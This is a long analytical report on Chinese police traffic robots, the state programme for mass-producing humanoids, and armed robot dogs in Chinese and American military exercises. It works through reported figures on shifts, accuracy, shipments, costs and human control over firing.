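The robots cannot issue tickets or make arrests, according to eWeek's *China’s Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings*, and they cannot make anyone stop. The Next Web attributes these limits to Chinese policing law, which grants coercive powers to officers and not to equipment. Reserving these powers for officers also avoids the question of who is responsible when a robot accuses the wrong person.

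The law is probably the main obstacle to robots issuing fines. The robot already records the violation and sends it to the police, so software could presumably issue the fine if the law allowed it. Shenzhen's authorities plan to use robots to collect evidence of traffic violations and help with drink-driving checks, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026).

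Arrests would remain difficult even if the law changed. Supcon designed the T2's arms for signalling, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that they could hold a struggling rider. A robot that moves between preset positions is also unlikely to catch a rider who drives off.

### How many hours do they work?

People's Daily reported on 26 June that the squad had completed 647.7 hours of service and issued more than 25,000 warnings. It is not obvious what the hours mean. The squad had then been on duty for 57 days, counting both the first and the last. If the figure adds up the hours of all 15 robots, each robot worked for

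647.7 ÷ (15 × 57) ≈ 0.76 hours a day, or about 45 minutes.

If it is the time during which the squad as a whole was on duty, the squad worked for

647.7 ÷ 57 ≈ 11.4 hours a day.

The other reports seem to support the longer day. 骆 and 李 write that the robots work from 7:30 am to 6:30 pm, with a midday break for charging, and spend more than nine hours a day on duty. Reuters also reports an 11-hour working day, and The Star reports eight to nine hours of operation.

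The number of warnings points to a different explanation, though. In the first three days, the robots issued 11,897 warnings, one every minute and 43 seconds. At that rate, the warnings would take

11,897 × 103 seconds ≈ 340 hours.

Three days have only 72 hours, so the interval must apply to each robot and the 340 hours must be the squad's total. That works out to 340 ÷ (3 × 15) ≈ 7.6 hours a day per robot, close to the reported eight to nine. At that pace, the 15 robots together would reach 647.7 hours in less than six days.

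The total that People's Daily published in late June therefore probably covers only the first week of May. The number of warnings also supports this, because the robots issued nearly 4,000 a day over the holiday and at that rate would have passed 25,000 within a week. By mid-September the count was above 230,000, which would be hard to reach if they had issued only 25,000 in the first eight weeks.

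So the robots do seem to work a full day shift, which is much better than the 5 to 15 minutes of active work that operators get from a Unitree G1 before it has to rest. Wheels make this easier, and so does a job that consists mostly of standing still. But a nine-hour day covers only 9 ÷ 24 = 38% of a round-the-clock post. If 80% of the robots were in working order, as in the earlier examples, one such post would need

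1 ÷ (0.38 × 0.8) ≈ 3.3 robots.

This assumes that the nine hours reflect the robot's limits. Police may have no use for a traffic robot at night, in which case the T2 could work longer.

### What 95% accuracy could mean

According to Supcon figures reported by Reuters, the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings, monthly cases of riding without a helmet and crossing stop lines had fallen by more than 40%, and the robots recognised violations with more than 95% accuracy. Reuters could not verify the figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not answer its request for comment.

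The company did not define accuracy in the report, and the word could refer to at least three things:

- the share of warnings that are correct
- the share of violations that the robot notices
- the share of all passers-by whom the robot classifies correctly, including those who do nothing wrong

If the figure means the share of warnings that were correct, up to 5% were mistaken. That would be at most 8,500 of the 170,000 warnings, or 11,500 of the 230,000 that police had counted by September. Each robot would then give about six mistaken warnings a day.

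The third meaning allows far more mistakes because, as with face recognition, most people who pass have done nothing wrong. Suppose 2,000 riders pass a robot, 100 of them break a rule, and the robot classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would correctly warn 95 offenders and wrongly warn 95 of the other 1,900 riders, so half of its warnings would be wrong. If that share held for all 230,000 warnings, about 115,000 of them would have been mistaken.

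If accuracy means the share of violations detected, a robot that warned everybody would score 100%, so high accuracy could still come with any number of mistaken warnings.

Supcon says it has tested the robots for thousands of hours, including in rush-hour traffic and poor weather, but strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors. An average of 95% could include much worse results at sunset. The Next Web found no independent audit of the robots' accuracy and notes that the police have not said how many of the robots' files led to a penalty. Those files would be a useful check because a person has reviewed them.

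Mistakes would be much more serious if the robot issued fines instead of reminders.

### Did the robots reduce violations?

A fall of more than 40% in violations would be a large effect for a machine that can only talk, but there could be other reasons for it. The robots started work during the May Day holiday, when the city was full of visitors, so a later month would probably have had fewer violations anyway. Police may also have increased their own checks. And if they chose junctions that had just had an unusually bad month, some of those would have improved without a robot.

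The number of violations recorded also depends on who or what counts them. A robot that faces one way misses violations behind it, and one that spends more time answering tourists' questions may record fewer. Fixed cameras that worked the same way before and after the robots arrived would give a fairer count.

The best test would compare junctions that have robots with similar junctions that do not:

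effect of the robots = change where there are robots − change where there are none

If violations fell by 40% at the robots' junctions and by 30% at the others, the robots would account for only about 10 percentage points of the drop. Ideally, the police would assign the robots to junctions at random. They have a good starting point for such a study, because there are fewer robots than the 28 junctions the development team had already surveyed, and the team had collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data, according to People's Daily.

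Cao says the aim is to remind people before bad behaviour becomes a habit. It would be easy to test whether the reminders change habits by observing riders in the evening, after the robots have left. If riders still wore helmets and stopped behind the line at 8 pm, the reminders would have worked. If they did so only while a robot was present, the police would need to keep one there.

The number of warnings is only weak evidence that behaviour improved. If all 15 robots worked nine hours on each of the 137 days up to mid-September, they issued one warning about every five minutes on average, compared with one every 1 minute 43 seconds in early May. Better behaviour could explain the drop, but so could smaller crowds or robots being out of service on some days.

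### Other cities and other bodies

Most of the other deployments are smaller than Hangzhou's and less well documented. In June 2025, police in Chengdu began testing robot dogs, wheeled robots and humanoids on a square with up to 100,000 visitors a day. The robots worked in pairs and changed over every two to three hours, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2025). A developer praised the wheeled robots for their speed control and stable video.

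EyeShenzhen's *Robot joins police for routine patrol* (2025) describes a 40 kg humanoid from the company EngineAI patrolling outside a Shenzhen shopping mall with a police officer in February 2025. In May 2026, the company's newer T800 joined a SWAT team on patrol in the city. A traffic robot in Shenzhen's Longgang district is more relevant to replacing people because it works without any police on site, according to Shenzhen Daily. It whistles at offenders and then makes corrective gestures.

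The Hunan government's *China's Robot Police Patrol Cities During Labor Day Holiday* (2026) reports that one humanoid in Kashgar and two in Ordos have directed traffic since the May holiday. Baoshan district government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) reports that two more work near an exhibition centre in Shanghai. The evidence for a deployment in Wuhu is a photograph of a uniformed humanoid at a junction, published in eWeek's *China Deploys ‘Robot Police’ to Manage Holiday Traffic Surge* (2026). The article does not explain who or what was controlling the robot.

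Hangzhou has also tried a robot with legs, the DR02 from the local company DEEP Robotics. The newspaper Dushi Kuaibao (2026) reported from a test during the October holiday. Company staff brought the robot to the junction in a large case and spent half an hour setting it up. An employee then steered it back and forth over the crossing. It stepped steadily off the kerb, recognised riders without helmets and told people over the line to step back.

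The employee said the DR02 could also navigate and avoid obstacles by itself. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it joined a patrol team at the race on 1 November and could follow preset routes between guard posts. Its legs let it step off a kerb, but this is a modest advantage over the T2 at a road junction with ramps. By then, the T2 had worked full days for months.

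The planned border deployment is the most ambitious. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, won a $37 million contract that includes putting its Walker S2 humanoids at the Fangchenggang crossing with Vietnam. IBTimes UK's *China Deploys Robots to Patrol Border Crossings as 'Embodied AI' Goes Public* describes plans for them to guide queues, patrol corridors, watch crowds and check the numbers and seals on containers. They would still alert human officials when someone needs to intervene. The robots can change their own batteries, which would help them work around the clock. They were due in December 2025, but it is unclear whether they arrived or how well they worked.

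| Deployment | Robots | Autonomy | People present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, T2, since May 2026 | 15 | Detects violations, warns people and moves between set positions | Police share some junctions and monitor all the robots |
| Chengdu, June 2025 | 5 of mixed types | Navigates, avoids obstacles and returns to its charger | Police on patrol with the robots |
| Shenzhen mall, February 2025 | 1 | Unclear | One officer beside it |
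| Shenzhen, Longgang, March 2026 | 1 | Detects violations, warns people and signals | No police on site |
| Shenzhen, T800, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | A SWAT team |
| Kashgar and Ordos, May 2026 | 1 and 2 | Signals to traffic; further details unclear | Unclear |
| Wuhu, May 2026 | At least 1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Shanghai, July 2026 | 2 | Reads traffic lights, detects violations and warns people | Robots assist the traffic police |
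| Hangzhou, DR02, October 2026 | 1 seen in the test | Detects violations and warns people; an employee steered it over the crossing | Company staff and traffic police |
| Hangzhou Marathon, DR02, November 2026 | Unclear | Follows preset routes, detects violations and warns people | Police managing the crowd |
| Fangchenggang border, planned for December 2025 | Unclear | Changes its own battery; control of other tasks unclear | Border officials |

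Supcon told Reuters in August that nearly 50 of its robots were working in about eight cities and that it expected close to 200 by the end of the year. To meet that target, it would have to add about 150 robots in little more than four months, roughly four times its pace over the previous three to four months, when it added about 35. With less than a month of the year left, it is unclear whether the company is on course. In mid-September, Hangzhou's own squad still had 15 robots.

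### More surveillance, or a rest for the police?

Surveillance is one of the two main reasons critics of such robots have to worry. At a presentation in July, a Hangzhou police officer said the robots exchange data with a digital duty room, so they act like "ten thousand eyes as one", according to Tide News (2026). DEEP Robotics advertises the DR02 as a way to cover the blind spots of fixed cameras and turn surveillance points into mobile patrols.

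Published descriptions of the T2 do not mention face recognition, and the robot addresses people by their clothes, which suggests that it does not need to identify them by name. But it already has cameras and a link to the police, so new software could add face recognition. Lawfare reported that other Chinese police robots already scan faces for wanted people.

The other worry is that people will get used to taking orders from machines. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, wrote on social media that robot traffic officers are becoming a routine part of city life, according to the Hangzhou government's *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026). During the DR02 test, a visiting girl got the robot to clap and make a heart sign, and a street cleaner sent a photo of the robot to her son, a robotics student. People who meet the robots this way may object less if the police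 later give the machines more power.

People may also obey a robot more readily than an officer. Chen Sanchuan, an officer who works beside a T2, said that people sometimes used to argue with him but accept the robot's reminders more easily because it shows no emotion. If he is right, such robots would be useful to any government that wants compliance. But this is one officer's impression, and people may find it easy to be polite to a robot that only asks them to move back a metre. In Arizona, Adam Pioth soon learned to ignore a guard robot that could do nothing to him.

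The police say the robots relieve officers of dull work. Officers at a junction spend hours whistling, shouting the same reminders and giving directions. At one crossing, the robot answered 430 requests for directions in the first three days of the May holiday, according to the legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), and a police officer there said this finally left his team free to deal with traffic and violations. *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次* (盛 and 李, 2026) reports that the squad answered questions or gave other help more than 11,000 times over four months. The squad issued about 20 times as many warnings.

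骆 and 李 report that the robots cut the police workload at important junctions by 30% to 50% at peak times. They do not explain how this was measured, but the figure is plausible. If two officers used to stand on opposite sides of a junction and a robot takes over one side, the number of officers there falls by half.

Both accounts can be true, since officers who no longer have to shout at cyclists have more time for other enforcement. So far, the robots are too few to make the police much less dependent on people. Fifteen robots working nine hours every day provide 945 hours a week, about as much as 24 people working 40-hour weeks. Hangzhou's police filled 133,000 shifts on security duty of all kinds over the October holiday, according to Zhejiang Online (2026). The T2 squad could add 105 shifts in a seven-day holiday, less than 0.1% of that number.

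## China's state programme for mass-producing humanoid robots

Chinese factories now build humanoids by the ten thousand, though Hangzhou's fifteen traffic robots hardly change how many police the city needs. The government has pushed for mass production since 2023, and its plan included guard duty from the start.

### The 2023 guidelines

China's industry ministry set its goals in *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023). By 2025, Chinese companies were to make breakthroughs in the robots' "brain", "cerebellum" (the software that controls movement) and limbs, secure their supply of core parts and begin batch production. By 2027, the ministry wants a reliable supply chain, an industry that is advanced by world standards and humanoids that contribute noticeably to economic growth.

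China met the production goal. It made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. The other goals are too vague to check easily.

The guidelines list guarding important sites as one use for humanoid robots. For this work, the ministry wanted robots that can move quickly and steadily over difficult ground, understand a situation and make decisions. The mention is one sentence in a nine-page document mostly about industry, so it is weak evidence that the programme has a coercive purpose, but it does show that officials had thought of using the robots as guards.

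The ministry also wanted a basic model with two legs, two arms and dexterous hands, which companies could modify for different jobs. This goal may matter more because, if it is met, a factory making warehouse robots could switch to guard robots without designing a new machine.

### Money, training grounds and standards

"Embodied intelligence", the Chinese term for AI that acts through a body such as a robot, first appeared in the government's annual work report in 2025. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists it among the industries of the future and calls for ways to boost funding and share risks, according to Xinhua's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026).

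A new national venture capital fund and three regional funds are to invest 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) in robotics and other new technologies over 20 years, MERICS reports. That averages 50 billion yuan a year for all these technologies together. China's robotics companies had revenue of more than 300 billion yuan in 2025, over six times that amount.

Local governments add their own money. Some pay up to 30% of the cost of automation projects or subsidise purchases of humanoids. The southern industrial city of Dongguan aims to have more than 1,000 robot-related companies with combined revenue of over 100 billion yuan by 2027, according to 东莞市工业和信息化局's *东莞市加快智能机器人产业创新发展行动计划（2025－2027年）* (2025).

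China is also building training grounds to record examples of manual tasks for robots to learn from. By June 2026 it had more than 70, with 46 more planned or under construction. Large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for startups. Some of the demand for humanoids comes from the programme itself, because the centres need robots. Leju Robotics has supplied several centres.

This data is hard to share because companies use different hardware and software. Common standards could help. In April 2025, the authorities approved work on the first national standards for humanoids, which cover perception, decision-making, movement and task execution, according to the Beijing government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). The industry ministry has also set up a standards committee.

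The state also buys robots. Police in dozens of cities use traffic robots, and in several provinces humanoids inspect electrical cabinets using a language model from State Grid, the state-owned power company. The total size of public procurement is unclear because the main shipment counts do not separate government buyers from private ones.

### A warning about a bubble

In November 2025, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. A Bloomberg report in Fortune (2025) called the warning a rare official expression of concern. More than 150 companies were making humanoids, and many of the robots were very similar. According to China Daily, the agency's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that the technology, business models and uses were still immature and that the rush could leave less room for research.

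The agency promised faster research on core technologies and more sites for training and testing, rather than trying to stop the boom. Global shipments in the first half of 2026 were roughly four to five times as high as a year earlier.

Investors ignored the warning too. On 19 August 2026, Unitree became the first humanoid maker to list on China's mainland stock market. Its shares rose 460% on the first day, valuing the company at more than 340 billion yuan, or about $50 billion, according to People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026). Unitree's accounts, reported in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), show revenue of 1.8 billion yuan and a net profit of 387 million in the first nine months of the year. At that rate, the company was valued at about 140 times its annual revenue and 660 times its annual profit.

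This looks like the bubble the agency described. But if it bursts, the factories will remain, and the state could buy robots or whole companies cheaply. Research would probably suffer more, since it depends on investors who will wait for a return.

### Forty thousand humanoids, or twenty thousand?

China shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world total, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The figure comes from the Committee of 100, an industry body with the same name as an organisation the ministry's guidelines had called for. Tao and Zhang do not explain what the committee counts as a humanoid.

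Other counts are much lower. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a second Chinese industry alliance's claim of just over 30,000. Three research firms put the worldwide figure at 19,000 to 25,000, as reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), a Counterpoint Research release (2026) and GDN Online.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | China's share |
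|---|---|---|
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 from China | 97% |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese companies | Almost all |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | 77.9% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | At least 86% |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 worldwide | Over 97% |

The lower counts are more believable. According to Counterpoint, the five largest makers, all Chinese, shipped about 19,500 humanoids in total, and Leju, the fifth largest, shipped 650. If China had shipped 40,000, the other 20,500 or so would have had to come from at least 32 smaller companies, each shipping nearly as many as Leju. The committee probably counted machines that the research firms leave out, such as toy-sized robots, or robots not yet delivered.

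*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) uses the same IDC data but puts China's share of shipments at 95% instead of 77.9%. The difference may be because Chinese companies made 95% of the robots, while customers in China received 77.9%. In that case, about one humanoid in six was a Chinese export.

These figures don't show that many robots have the two legs and dexterous hands in the ministry's own description. Counterpoint ranks Galbot third, but Galbot's S1 has two arms on a wheeled base. Unitree's best-selling humanoid, the G1, has legs but is only about 1.3 metres tall, and the standard version has no dexterous hands.

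AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 15,000 humanoids in total by June 2026. The first 5,000 took more than two years and the next 10,000 only six months, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*. By September the total was 20,000, so production was no longer speeding up much. The company had expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026 alone. To reach even the lower figure, it would have to ship more robots in the last three months of the year than the 20,000 it had built since it was founded.

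The market as a whole is still growing. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and 38,000 in the first nine months. IDC expects more than 750,000 in 2030.

American companies make far fewer humanoids than Chinese companies. Tesla, Figure and Agility each shipped between 150 and 500 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Counterpoint gives Tesla a higher figure, nearly 5% of that year's market, which would be almost 800 robots (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Smart Analytics Global estimates that all makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 in the first half of 2026. In 2023 Agility announced a factory to make 10,000 robots a year, and in 2025 Figure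 announced a production line for up to 12,000. The American import ban of July 2026 may bring American companies customers.

### Dancers, students and a few workers

Counterpoint found that more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to shows, research and the production of training data rather than ordinary work. Another 19% went to services such as guiding visitors or fetching medicines in unstaffed pharmacies, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

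TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), by contrast, puts more than 70% in "industrial and commercial applications". Both figures can be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to dance at events, a popular use of AgiBot's small X2.

Factories and warehouses received about 18% of 22,000 robots, or roughly 4,000, according to Counterpoint. Many of these are in trials. In August, nearly ten large carmakers were still testing such robots, and the founder of UBTECH has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. Robots in services, factories and warehouses together make up only 37% of shipments, and the share doing sustained work is probably much lower.

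AgiBot has given one of the more detailed accounts of factory work. In June, eight of its robots loaded and moved parts on a tablet production line around the clock for six days. According to the company, they placed parts to within a millimetre and separated good products from faulty ones without a mistake. The first workstation took about four months to set up, but later ones took one to two weeks. The first guard post might also take a long time to set up, with later ones going faster where the building and duties are similar.

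Zhan Kun, who runs AgiBot's supply chain, said the main bottleneck was finding profitable uses for the robots. The company can build more robots than its customers have uses for.

### What a robot costs

MERICS puts the average price of a Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (€36,000 to €62,500) and cites an estimate by Guotai Securities of what a factory could afford. If a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the owner wants the money back in two years, the limit is

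2 × 80,000 = 160,000 yuan.

This assumes that the robot fully replaces the worker. A robot that is half as efficient saves only 40,000 yuan a year, so the limit falls to 80,000.

Judging by their accounts, the makers already seem to sell robots for less than MERICS's average. In the first half of 2026, AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids and had revenue of close to 2 billion yuan, which is at most about 206,000 yuan per robot. The same calculation gives 165,000 yuan for Unitree, but the true figure must be lower because Unitree also sells robot dogs. Small, cheap models such as the G1 bring the average down.

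A government that wants guards who won't refuse orders does not need to recover its money within two years. It may not need humanoids for simple patrols. DEEP Robotics now sells a quadruped for industrial parks and security patrols for around 100,000 yuan, about 15 months of that worker's wages.

### From robots to coercive power

If every humanoid shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 could stand guard, the 38,000 robots could fill 10,000 to 18,000 round-the-clock posts, based on the estimate of 2.1 to 3.8 G1 robots per post. That equals 30,000 to 54,000 eight-hour shifts a day. Hangzhou's police filled an average of 19,000 security shifts a day over the October holiday, so the robots could cover two or three cities like Hangzhou. If IDC's forecast for 2030 is right, that year's robots could cover about 30 to 55 such cities.

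Mass production should also make robots cheaper. In many industries, the price falls by a roughly constant fraction *r* each time total output doubles:

price after *k* doublings = starting price × (1 − *r*)^*k*

If a robot's cost falls by 15% each time total output doubles, which is an assumption, one that costs 300,000 yuan today would cost 160,000 after about 3.9 doublings, or a 15-fold increase. Makers will have built roughly 70,000 humanoids by the end of 2026, so total output would need to reach about a million. On current forecasts, that would happen around 2030.

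The factories could probably switch to a guard model quickly. About 60% of the new suppliers AgiBot took on last year were carmakers' suppliers or listed companies, which are used to producing in large numbers. The state also strongly influences who gets the robots. MERICS expects that makers may find it increasingly hard to avoid ties with the police and the armed forces, although many try to.

Most of today's humanoids are small machines built for shows and laboratories, and many could not stand guard. With better software, a G1 could patrol and give warnings. But a robot without fingers still could not grip someone's wrist, so a government that wanted robots to make arrests would have to replace much of the present fleet.

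Building more robots does not make each one more reliable either. A robot that completes 44% of its searches does no better in a fleet of ten thousand. Large numbers help when another robot can start again after a failure. If the failures are independent, at least one of three robots succeeds

1 − 0.56³ = 82% of the time.

This would work for checking an empty building. It is no use if the first robot lets a prisoner escape or crushes someone's chest.

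Large fleets can improve reliability indirectly, because they reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one robot in 1,000 each month would probably never appear in a laboratory with ten robots, but it would appear about ten times a month in a fleet of 10,000. The robots have to work long hours for such faults to appear, and a three-minute dance at a trade fair reveals little about how joints will wear. The third-quarter growth in the use of robots in shops, theme parks and public venues is therefore more useful than more sales to laboratories. These robots also gather data on how to move among people, though not on how to restrain someone who fights back.

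Dependence on foreign suppliers could slow the programme. Most major Chinese makers use chips or software from the American company Nvidia, and three German and Japanese companies provide 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement. AgiBot considers chip supply one of its main problems and is looking for other sources.

Wang Xingxing, Unitree's chief executive, expects robots to be able to do most tasks in unfamiliar places on a simple command within two to three years if things go well, and within ten at the latest. His company sells robots, so he has an incentive to be optimistic. But China's capacity to build robots is growing faster than the robots' abilities, so once a model can do guard work, China could probably build tens of thousands of units within a year.

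Other governments could buy these robots too. In the first quarter of 2026, China exported robots of all kinds worth 11.3 billion yuan to 148 countries, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A ruler whose country has no robot industry would depend on Chinese companies for spare parts and software updates, and so would need Beijing's continued goodwill as well as local mechanics.

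## Armed four-legged robots in Chinese and American military exercises

Unitree sold more than 18,000 robot dogs and 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to company filings reported by the Reuters journalist Martina (2026) in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has mounted rifles on some Unitree robot dogs and on larger four-legged robots from other makers. A regime could use an armed robot dog to hold a street or to go first through a door, but not to handcuff anyone.

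### A rifle in Cambodia

In May 2024, the PLA took two kinds of four-legged robot to Golden Dragon, a joint exercise in Cambodia. CCTV+'s *Robot dog highlighted at China-Cambodia joint military exercise* (2024), the script Chinese state television sent out with its footage, describes both. The smaller robot weighed 15 kg, scouted ahead and could plan a route and avoid obstacles by itself. The larger one weighed about 50 kg, carried a rifle and moved "under the control of an operator".

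Some later coverage confused the armed robot with the scout. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) says the armed robot can do many tasks autonomously, but the script attributes route planning only to the scout. A person therefore steered the robot with the rifle. It is unclear whether the same person aimed and fired, and how far away they stood.

In one session of a joint exercise by China and Cambodia, an armed robot dog led an assault on a building where soldiers playing terrorists were hiding, according to Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024). The exercise was partly meant to practice freeing hostages in towns, but the article mentions no hostages in this building. If there were none, the soldiers could treat everyone inside as a target.

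AFP's *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills* (2024) reported that on the opening day, handlers showed foreign journalists the armed robots only walking, not shooting. An unnamed Chinese military expert told Global Times that the robots must be fairly mature, because armies don't usually bring new equipment to a joint exercise. That is weak evidence, since armies also use such exercises to impress their partners.

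### Robot wolves on a beach and in alleys

Since July 2025, Chinese state television has shown armed quadrupeds that it calls "robot wolves". They first joined a drill with two motorised infantry companies of the 76th Group Army, according to *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025). The Week's *Chinese robot wolves armed with assault rifles the new threat* (2025) reports that the robots weighed nearly 70 kg each and that one soldier described commanding and operating one for the first time.

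The state-owned arms maker Norinco now offers three models to foreign buyers, for attack, scouting and transport. Its project manager says they carry 25 kg, climb 30 cm steps and reach 15 km/h, according to Asia News Network's *China’s robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026). A fit adult could run faster than that over a short distance.

The best-documented drill is a mock beach landing by the 72nd Group Army, which would probably take part in an invasion of Taiwan. State television showed it in October 2025. Soldiers directed the wolves by remote control through sand and obstacles while the robots fired to suppress the defenders, according to *State Television Shows Chinese Military Using LiDAR-Equipped Robotic “Wolves”* (2025) from FDD, an American think tank that wants tighter restrictions on Chinese technology. In another clip, a wolf scouted along a road ahead of a column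 of soldiers and appeared to find its own way. Army Recognition's *Chinese Military Tests Armed Robot Dogs and FPV Drones in Amphibious Drill* (2025) adds that other robots carried ammunition, and some carried explosives to blast gaps in the obstacles.

*PR Video Of The Day* (2025), a blog post on the Chinese military, points out that the defenders in the clip wipe out all the robots. State television had little reason to invent this, although the scriptwriters may have wanted to show robots taking losses in place of soldiers. The defenders flew no drones, which probably made the landing easier than a real one would be.

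In March 2026, Chinese state television showed robot wolves in simulated street fighting for the first time. More than 100 wolves approached and encircled enemies in alleys and fired at targets, according to TVB News' *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the wolves coordinate with each other, so one soldier can direct a group without steering each robot.

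| Exercise | What the robots did | Who controlled them | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, May 2024 | Led an assault on a building | An operator steered; who fired is unclear | Soldiers playing terrorists |
| PLA video, April 2025 | A Unitree Go2 fired a rifle on a training ground | Unclear | A target |
| 76th Group Army, July 2025 | Attacked alongside infantry, tanks and drones | A soldier operated at least one of them | A mock enemy |
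| Beach landing, October 2025 | Fired at defenders, blasted obstacles, carried ammunition | Remote control; one apparently scouted by itself | Mock defenders without drones |
| Tibet, December 2025 | Scouted, cleared mines, attacked and carried medical supplies above 4,300 metres | Unclear | Unclear |
| Street fighting, March 2026 | Encircled and fired at enemies in alleys | One soldier could direct a group | A mock enemy |

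The operator's distance from the robot is unclear in all six cases. That distance affects the troops' safety, because an operator who has to stay within 50 metres of a robot is still within rifle range of anyone shooting at it.

It is also hard to tell how many units use the robots regularly. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* (Younten, 2026) lists drills with four-legged robots in all four major Chinese army formations facing India and concludes that the robots are now "standing doctrine", but acknowledges that all of the primary evidence comes from state media and the army's own accounts. A unit that appears on television with a few robots may have borrowed them. Many ordinary PLA units lack the confidence and technical skill to use autonomous systems in combat, according to a RAND study that Younten cites.

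Such evidence can easily mislead. For example, Younten writes that a robot the army tested in Tibet in April 2026 carried an acoustic weapon, which could drive people out of hiding with disorienting sound. But the headline of the Chinese report behind this claim describes a robot with a big loudspeaker that played soldiers the signal to charge. Even an ordinary loudspeaker would be useful for giving orders to a crowd.

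### Deciding who may be shot

The drills show that a quadruped can carry a rifle over rough ground and fire it on command, but they provide very little evidence about whether a robot can recognise whom it may fire at. Everyone on the beach ahead in a mock landing is an enemy, so software that marked every human shape as a target would make no mistakes there, but in an occupied town it would mark shoppers, children and the army's own informers.

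Norinco's wolves lock on to a target, notify a human controller and wait for permission to fire. According to *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), PLA writers describe a looser arrangement, "human-set intent, machine-executed operations". Commanders set the goals and limits, and machines carry out the tasks and reassign units as the fight changes. This could mean that a person approves every shot or only the mission.

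Approval also becomes less meaningful as one soldier takes on more robots. If ten wolves each find a possible target once a minute, their controller has

60 ÷ 10 = 6 seconds per decision.

Six seconds may be enough to confirm that a figure on a beach is holding a rifle, but it is far too short to tell whether a man at a roadblock is reaching for a weapon or his papers, particularly on a small screen.

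One soldier controlling ten armed robots also replaces ten soldiers who might each refuse to shoot. But if that one soldier refused, none of the robots would fire, so a ruler would have to choose the controllers carefully.

China's internal security forces are also interested in the robots. Singleton and colleagues report that public tenders indicate the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that handles riots and counter-terrorism, has sought support services for robot dogs through companies including Unitree. The tenders are not evidence that the force has armed any of the robots.

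### Recoil, weight, noise and radio

Rifles are hard on light robots. A shot from a typical assault rifle has a momentum of about 5 kilogram-metres per second. If nothing held the robot in place, each shot would push it backwards at

speed = momentum ÷ mass,

which is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 metres per second for the larger robot in Cambodia and 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 for one as light as the scout. The feet grip the ground and take up much of this push, but the body still rocks, and the robot has to steady itself before it can aim again.

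Small movements of the body cause large errors at a distance:

miss = distance × tan(error in the angle of the gun)

An aiming error of one degree moves the shot by 17 cm at 10 metres and 87 cm at 50 metres. This hardly mattered on the beach, because gunfire can keep defenders behind cover even when it misses. In a street, 87 cm is enough to hit the person standing next to the target. Norinco advertises precision strikes at hundreds of metres but gave no hit rate with the claim.

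Weapons also use up the load a robot can carry and shorten its running time. If the power a robot needs is proportional to its total weight, then

running time with a load = running time without it × robot's mass ÷ total mass.

If walking time falls in proportion to total weight, a 50 kg robot that walks for two hours unloaded would walk for 80 minutes with a 25 kg load (2 × 50 ÷ 75 = 1.33 hours). Norinco says its robot wolves run for at least two hours and that soldiers can change the batteries quickly. Quick changes make battery life a smaller problem at a checkpoint with a charger than on a long patrol.

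Army Recognition also describes legged robots as noisy, easy to see with heat sensors and fragile under fire. These weaknesses matter less in policing than in war, because a checkpoint guard doesn't need to be quiet and most crowds don't shoot at police. Noise would still be a drawback in a raid, since the people inside would hear the robot coming.

A robot that needs a person's permission to fire also needs a radio link. Thick walls can weaken the signal, and an enemy can jam it, which is why Younten recommends that India invest in jamming equipment. An army could solve the problem by letting its robots fire without permission when the link fails, but then no person would be left who could refuse, and nobody could see what the robots were aiming at.

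### American trials and unarmed scouts elsewhere

American forces have also tested armed four-legged robots, on a smaller scale. In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 so they could fire it remotely, Martina reports. Like the Chinese footage, the trial showed that the robot could carry and fire the weapon, but a person had to decide when to fire it.

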